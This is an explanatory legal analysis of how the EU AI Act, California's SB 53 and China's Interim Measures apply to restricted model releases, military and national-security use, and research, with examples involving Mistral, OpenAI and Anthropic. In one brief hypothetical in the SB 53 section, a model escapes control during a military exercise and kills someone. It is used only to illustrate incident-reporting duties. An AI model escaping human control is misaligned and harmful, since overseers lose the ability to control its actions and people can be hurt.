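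A developer could keep all its early customers outside the EU. For example, if Anthropic offered a model only to American security companies, and they used it to find flaws in software that Europeans run, Europeans would benefit but the model would probably not be on the EU market. If one of those companies then built the model into a product and sold that product in Europe, Anthropic would normally be the provider of a model on the EU market, unless it had clearly excluded that use.

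Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to even one "third party", unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The exception depends on that purpose, and the developer's label for the programme matters little. If a company uses a "preview" model to repair its own software, evaluation isn't the main purpose, even if the company sends the developer useful feedback. If the company spends most of its time probing the model and reporting the results, the exception probably applies.

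By that test, giving companies early access to Mythos Preview, Astra or Argon for use in their own work is deployment. The developer must publish its transparency report before or when the first such company gets access, even though the public can't use the model yet. This makes little practical difference for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published a system card, which can serve as the report.

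A later public release may not require a second report. The duty applies to a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, and a model that companies have used for three months is arguably no longer new. If the developer removes some capabilities or adds much stronger safeguards before that release, the public version might count as substantially modified. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a model is substantially modified.

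In China, it is unclear whether a restricted release counts as serving the "public", as it is with sales to business customers. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to invited users as a trial in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, after getting approval. The Interim Measures were in force for only the last two weeks of that trial, so it is weak evidence that an invitation-only service needs no filing. A developer that invites 50 companies can argue that it has selected partners and isn't serving the public. That argument is weaker if those companies offer the model to their own customers, which would also make the companies providers themselves.

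Use within a corporate group is harder to classify under California's SB 53, which doesn't define "third party". If xAI lets engineers at its parent, SpaceX, use an unreleased Grok model, that is deployment if SpaceX is a third party and internal use if it isn't. Internal use seems the better reading, because a parent company is not a third party in ordinary business language. On that reading, buying a company can change which rules apply to its use of a model. Before SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, giving Cursor's programmers a frontier model for their daily work would have required a public report. Since the purchase, it probably requires only a confidential summary to the state.

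## What is exempt for military, national-security and research purposes?

Supplying an army does not fully exempt a developer from any of the three regimes. The AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion doesn't mention models, so a company that sells a model commercially still has its Chapter V duties if an army also buys it. California's SB 53 has no military exemption, only three narrower clauses that defer to the federal government. China's Interim Measures don't mention the armed forces, which fall outside the rules as long as they offer nothing to the public. The EU exempts models whose only purpose is research, and China exempts research until the public can use the result. SB 53 would treat a university that trained a large enough model as a frontier developer.

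### The EU's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) preserves the member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption also covers systems that haven't been supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. For example, the Act doesn't apply to a military system that runs in Virginia and produces translations for American officers at a base in Germany.

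The exclusion applies regardless of who supplies or uses the system, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The civil-society group ECNL (2022) complained that an earlier draft left this unclear for companies that build military systems on their own initiative and then try to sell them to governments. The final wording mostly resolves this, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the supply or use, not on who ordered the system.

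Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains how the Act treats products with both military and civilian customers, but it discusses only AI systems. The last column of the table is an inference from Article 2(3) and the rules on market placement.

| Situation | The system | The general-purpose model inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold only to a defence ministry | Exempt | Covered if the provider also supplies the model to others in the EU; otherwise unclear |
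| Sold to a ministry and to civilian customers | Covered, though the ministry's military use is exempt | Covered |
| Sold to civilians, then used by an army | The army's use is exempt | Covered |
| Built for an army, then used by police or a relief agency | Covered for the new use | Unclear if the model was never on the market |

In the last case, the recital makes whoever uses the system for the new purpose responsible for its compliance with the Act. If an army lends its drone-imagery software to a fire brigade during a flood, even for a week, the brigade should ensure that the software complies.

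The 2026 amendments left the exclusion in place. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) changes paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, none of which concerns military use or research.

### Does the exclusion cover models?

Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which cover research and testing before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models", while Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems". The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* makes the same distinction in its summary of the exemptions. Courts usually assume that such differences in wording are deliberate.

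For a model already on sale in the EU, the omission means that selling it to a military customer does not change whether the Act applies. A model that a developer trains for a defence ministry and supplies to nobody else is a harder case. Read literally, the Act covers it, because a sale to a ministry is still supply in the course of a commercial activity. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions also favour a narrow interpretation of the military, national-security and research exclusions.

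The case for exemption starts from the first rule in Article 2(3), which protects Member States' national-security powers. The AI Office would arguably interfere with those powers if it could demand the technical file of a model built for an intelligence service. The developer would also usually deliver the model as part of a complete system, with an interface and tools, and that system is exempt. It would be odd if delivering an exempt system made the model inside it subject to Chapter V.

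The argument for exemption seems stronger for a model built to order and kept within a ministry. It is much weaker if the developer offers the same model to anyone else. No court has considered either case.

### The reasons for the exclusion, and a legal challenge

Recital 24 gives separate reasons for exempting defence and national security. Military activities, including the use of lethal force, are subject to public international law, which the recital calls the more appropriate framework. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU's founding treaty and has its own operational needs and national rules.

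In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the Act's exclusion conflicts with EU case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice limited the national-security exception to activities that governments carry out themselves, so EU law applied when a state imposed duties on private companies. Because the AI Act exempts private companies too, she thinks a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

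That outcome is possible but far from certain. The 2020 case concerned whether existing EU privacy rules applied to measures that states had imposed on telecoms companies. The AI Act is a new law, and the EU's legislators don't have to regulate everything they could, so a court might accept the exclusion as their choice.

Vogiatzoglou's second, more practical objection is that a company selling a system to a domestic intelligence service can't know whether the service will use it against threats to national security or to public security, which the Act covers. The Court treats a national-security threat as serious and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. Critics fear that governments will label border control or ordinary policing as national security. Data-protection and human-rights law still limit what governments can do with such systems,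 particularly if the personal data came from private companies.

She also concludes that companies selling to both kinds of customer will have to develop two versions, one compliant with the Act and one not. Recital 24 doesn't require that. A company can sell the compliant version to everybody, and the Act won't apply to the army's use of it.

### Scientific research in the EU

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. According to Recital 25, the exemption is meant to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

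The exemption has no compute limit. If a consortium of universities trained and used a model with 10^26 operations solely to study how language models learn, it would have no systemic-risk duties. Under the recital, other systems used in research remain within the Act, so Anthropic has the same duties for a general product like Claude when scientists use it as when anyone else does.

The exemption is less clear for AI companies that use their own models to do AI research. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that internal models fall outside the Act only if the company developed and deployed them solely for scientific research. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately and exempts it only until the product reaches the market or enters service. This suggests that a model that helps OpenAI build its next commercial model isn't solely for scientific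 research. A model used only to test a theory about neural networks has a better claim to the exemption, even inside a company.

Article 2(6) exempts a model only if it has been "put into service", but Article 3(11) defines that phrase only for systems. Read literally, the exemption could never cover a model on its own, and the word "models" in Article 2(6) would have no effect. A court would probably avoid that reading.

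Researchers worry about how publishing affects their exemption. Many AI conferences encourage authors to share their code and models, but once a model is public, anyone can use it for anything, and its authors will find it harder to show that science was its sole purpose. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), a position paper, advises researchers to check whether their work concerns a category that the Act regulates, and notes that adding a user interface is enough to turn a model into a system.

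A research-only licence would help developers show that their model qualifies for the research exemption, but it would also rule out the open-source exception. Most academic models fall outside the rules for other reasons, since they are either trained with fewer than 10^23 operations or not supplied commercially.

### California's three clauses

The first of SB 53's relevant clauses, all reproduced in AGORA, excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. If scientists at a federal weapons laboratory lawfully used a frontier model to design a warhead, the danger from that work wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, and the developer wouldn't have to address it in its safety framework. The developer would still have to consider whether the same model could help a terrorist.

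The clause leaves some duties connected with federal work in place. Developers must still report stolen weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, because neither definition depends on catastrophic risk. If a model escaped control during a military exercise and killed somebody, the developer would have to report it unless another clause exempted the incident. The exclusion covers only the US federal government, not California's police or foreign armies.

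The second clause, in section 5(d) of the bill, says the act doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. Suppose the Pentagon buys a new frontier model under a contract that requires the model's existence to stay secret. Handing the model to the Pentagon counts as deployment, which normally requires a public transparency report, but publishing one would break the contract. The developer could skip the report but would still have to protect its whistleblowers, because that duty doesn't conflict with the contract.

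A contract that merely makes compliance awkward wouldn't be enough. The clause also requires the contract to be between the agency and the developer. If a defence contractor buys the model and supplies it to the Pentagon, a secrecy term in the developer's agreement with the contractor probably doesn't count. But the act doesn't expressly prevent an agency and a developer from writing a conflicting term into their contract to avoid a Californian duty.

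The third clause lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect US national security, among other interests. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The clause doesn't cover incident and whistleblower reports sent to the state, but officials must strongly consider national security before passing those on.

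The act's findings don't explain the federal clauses. The likely reason for them is that the Constitution generally bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations, so California may have given up little enforceable power by including them.

### Universities in California

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, with no exception for research. Stanford, for example, would become a frontier developer if it started a training run of more than 10^26 operations, even if it never intended to release the model. Because all revenue counts, including tuition and research grants, Stanford's annual revenue of several billion dollars would also make it a large frontier developer, which must have a safety framework.

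The act doesn't define "person", so a public university such as Berkeley could argue that the word excludes state bodies. California's courts sometimes read general words in a statute as excluding public agencies.

The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, expressly exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

No university is known to have come near the threshold. SB 53 could bring universities somewhat closer, because it provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be set up within the University of California if possible. That part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

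### China

Article 2 of China's Interim Measures excludes companies, research and educational institutions, industry associations and public cultural bodies that don't serve the mainland public. The exclusion depends on the audience, so an organisation can qualify even if research isn't its only purpose. Under this exclusion, a university in Beijing can train a model of any size for its own laboratories, and so can a company that hopes to make money from its model later. If the university opens the model to the public as a chatbot, it becomes a provider under the Measures.

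The Measures give no explicit reason for this exclusion, but they commit the state to encouraging innovation and to "tolerant and cautious" regulation, which is consistent with exempting laboratories.

The Chinese Measures don't mention the military. The list of exempt organisations in Article 2 is open-ended, but an army that uses a model only for its own staff doesn't need to be on it, because the Measures cover only services to the public. The seven authorities that issued them, including the ministries of education and public security, are civilian, and none commands the armed forces. If the army opened a recruitment chatbot to everyone, it would be a public service and nothing in the text would exempt it, though a civilian regulator might not insist on a filing.

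China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law leave the rules for protecting military networks and military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Neither law's military provision is specifically about AI models, and the Commission doesn't seem to have published any rules for developing them.

### One developer, two customers

Mistral is the clearest European case of a developer that supplies both the public and an army. It offers a public chatbot, Le Chat, and signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry on 16 December 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* reported that the agreement runs for three years at an undisclosed price and could be used for transcription, translation and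 document analysis, among other things. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* adds that Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data and run its products on French infrastructure.

Mistral puts the model behind Le Chat on the EU market, so it has Chapter V duties for that model. The ministry's version is exempt as a system while the ministry uses it only for defence. But the agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, which also do civilian work. If the hydrographic service used a Mistral assistant to write notices for merchant ships, the exclusion wouldn't cover that use. The practical effect would be small, because such an assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

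The fine-tuned model is a harder case because the Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as one model. In principle, Mistral's technical file for the commercial model should therefore also describe the defence version. France could invoke the first rule in Article 2(3) and object that the file would reveal what its armed forces trained the model to do. The guidelines on general-purpose models don't resolve this.

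The ministry also runs an internal platform, GenIAl, on open-weight models. LeMagIT reports that the platform had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. An army can download open weights without a contract with the developer, and doing so doesn't change the developer's duties.

In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative use. OpenAI already has duties under SB 53 because of the models behind ChatGPT. It doesn't need to publish a second transparency report to give the Pentagon one of those models unless it substantially modifies the model. The new report could contain redactions, and the requirement wouldn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicted with the contract.

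No Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable contract, so the Chinese example here is hypothetical. If Alibaba supplied a version of Qwen to the armed forces, Alibaba's public chatbot would still need a filing, but the military version would fall outside the Measures. The two versions wouldn't be completely separate, because regulators inspecting the public service can ask Alibaba to explain its training data and algorithms. Inspectors must keep any state secrets they learn confidential.

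The table applies to a developer whose models are large enough to fall under SB 53 and whose military customer is the defence ministry of the place named in each column.

| Product | EU | California (Pentagon as customer) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Model covered | Covered, with a transparency report | Covered, normally with a filing |
| Defence version of the same model | System exempt, model still covered | Covered; a new report only if substantially modified | Outside the Measures |
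| Separate model trained only for the ministry | System exempt, model unclear | Covered, subject to the federal clauses | Outside the Measures |

### Do the exemptions remove the most dangerous uses?

Critics argue that the exemptions apply where AI could do the most harm. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi, who says military systems are designed around surveillance and treat people as potential threats. He objects that regulators can check such a system only when it enters civilian use, too late to examine how its developers collected the data and trained the model. No single EU institution tracks AI systems built with European Defence Fund money after the projects end.

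Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, told Besliu that military AI is already governed, because defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was not persuaded, because military systems keep changing and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements.

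Gambula is right that armies have their own controls, and an army has good reason to reject a weapon that doesn't work. But those controls mostly serve the buyer and don't give outsiders the kind of information that Chapter V or SB 53 requires. The criticism is weaker for general-purpose models than for weapons, because a developer that also sells the model to the public must still assess its dangers in the EU if the model has systemic risk, and in California if the developer is large enough. The criticism applies fully to a model built only for an army, which may never go through any of the three regimes' checks.

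Where the law does not address military use, the developer's own terms may be the main limit on it. Besliu reports that Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. SB 53 requires a large developer to keep any such safeguard it has promised in its safety framework, but a federal contract that required removing the safeguard would override that duty. To keep the safeguard, the developer would have to refuse the term before signing.
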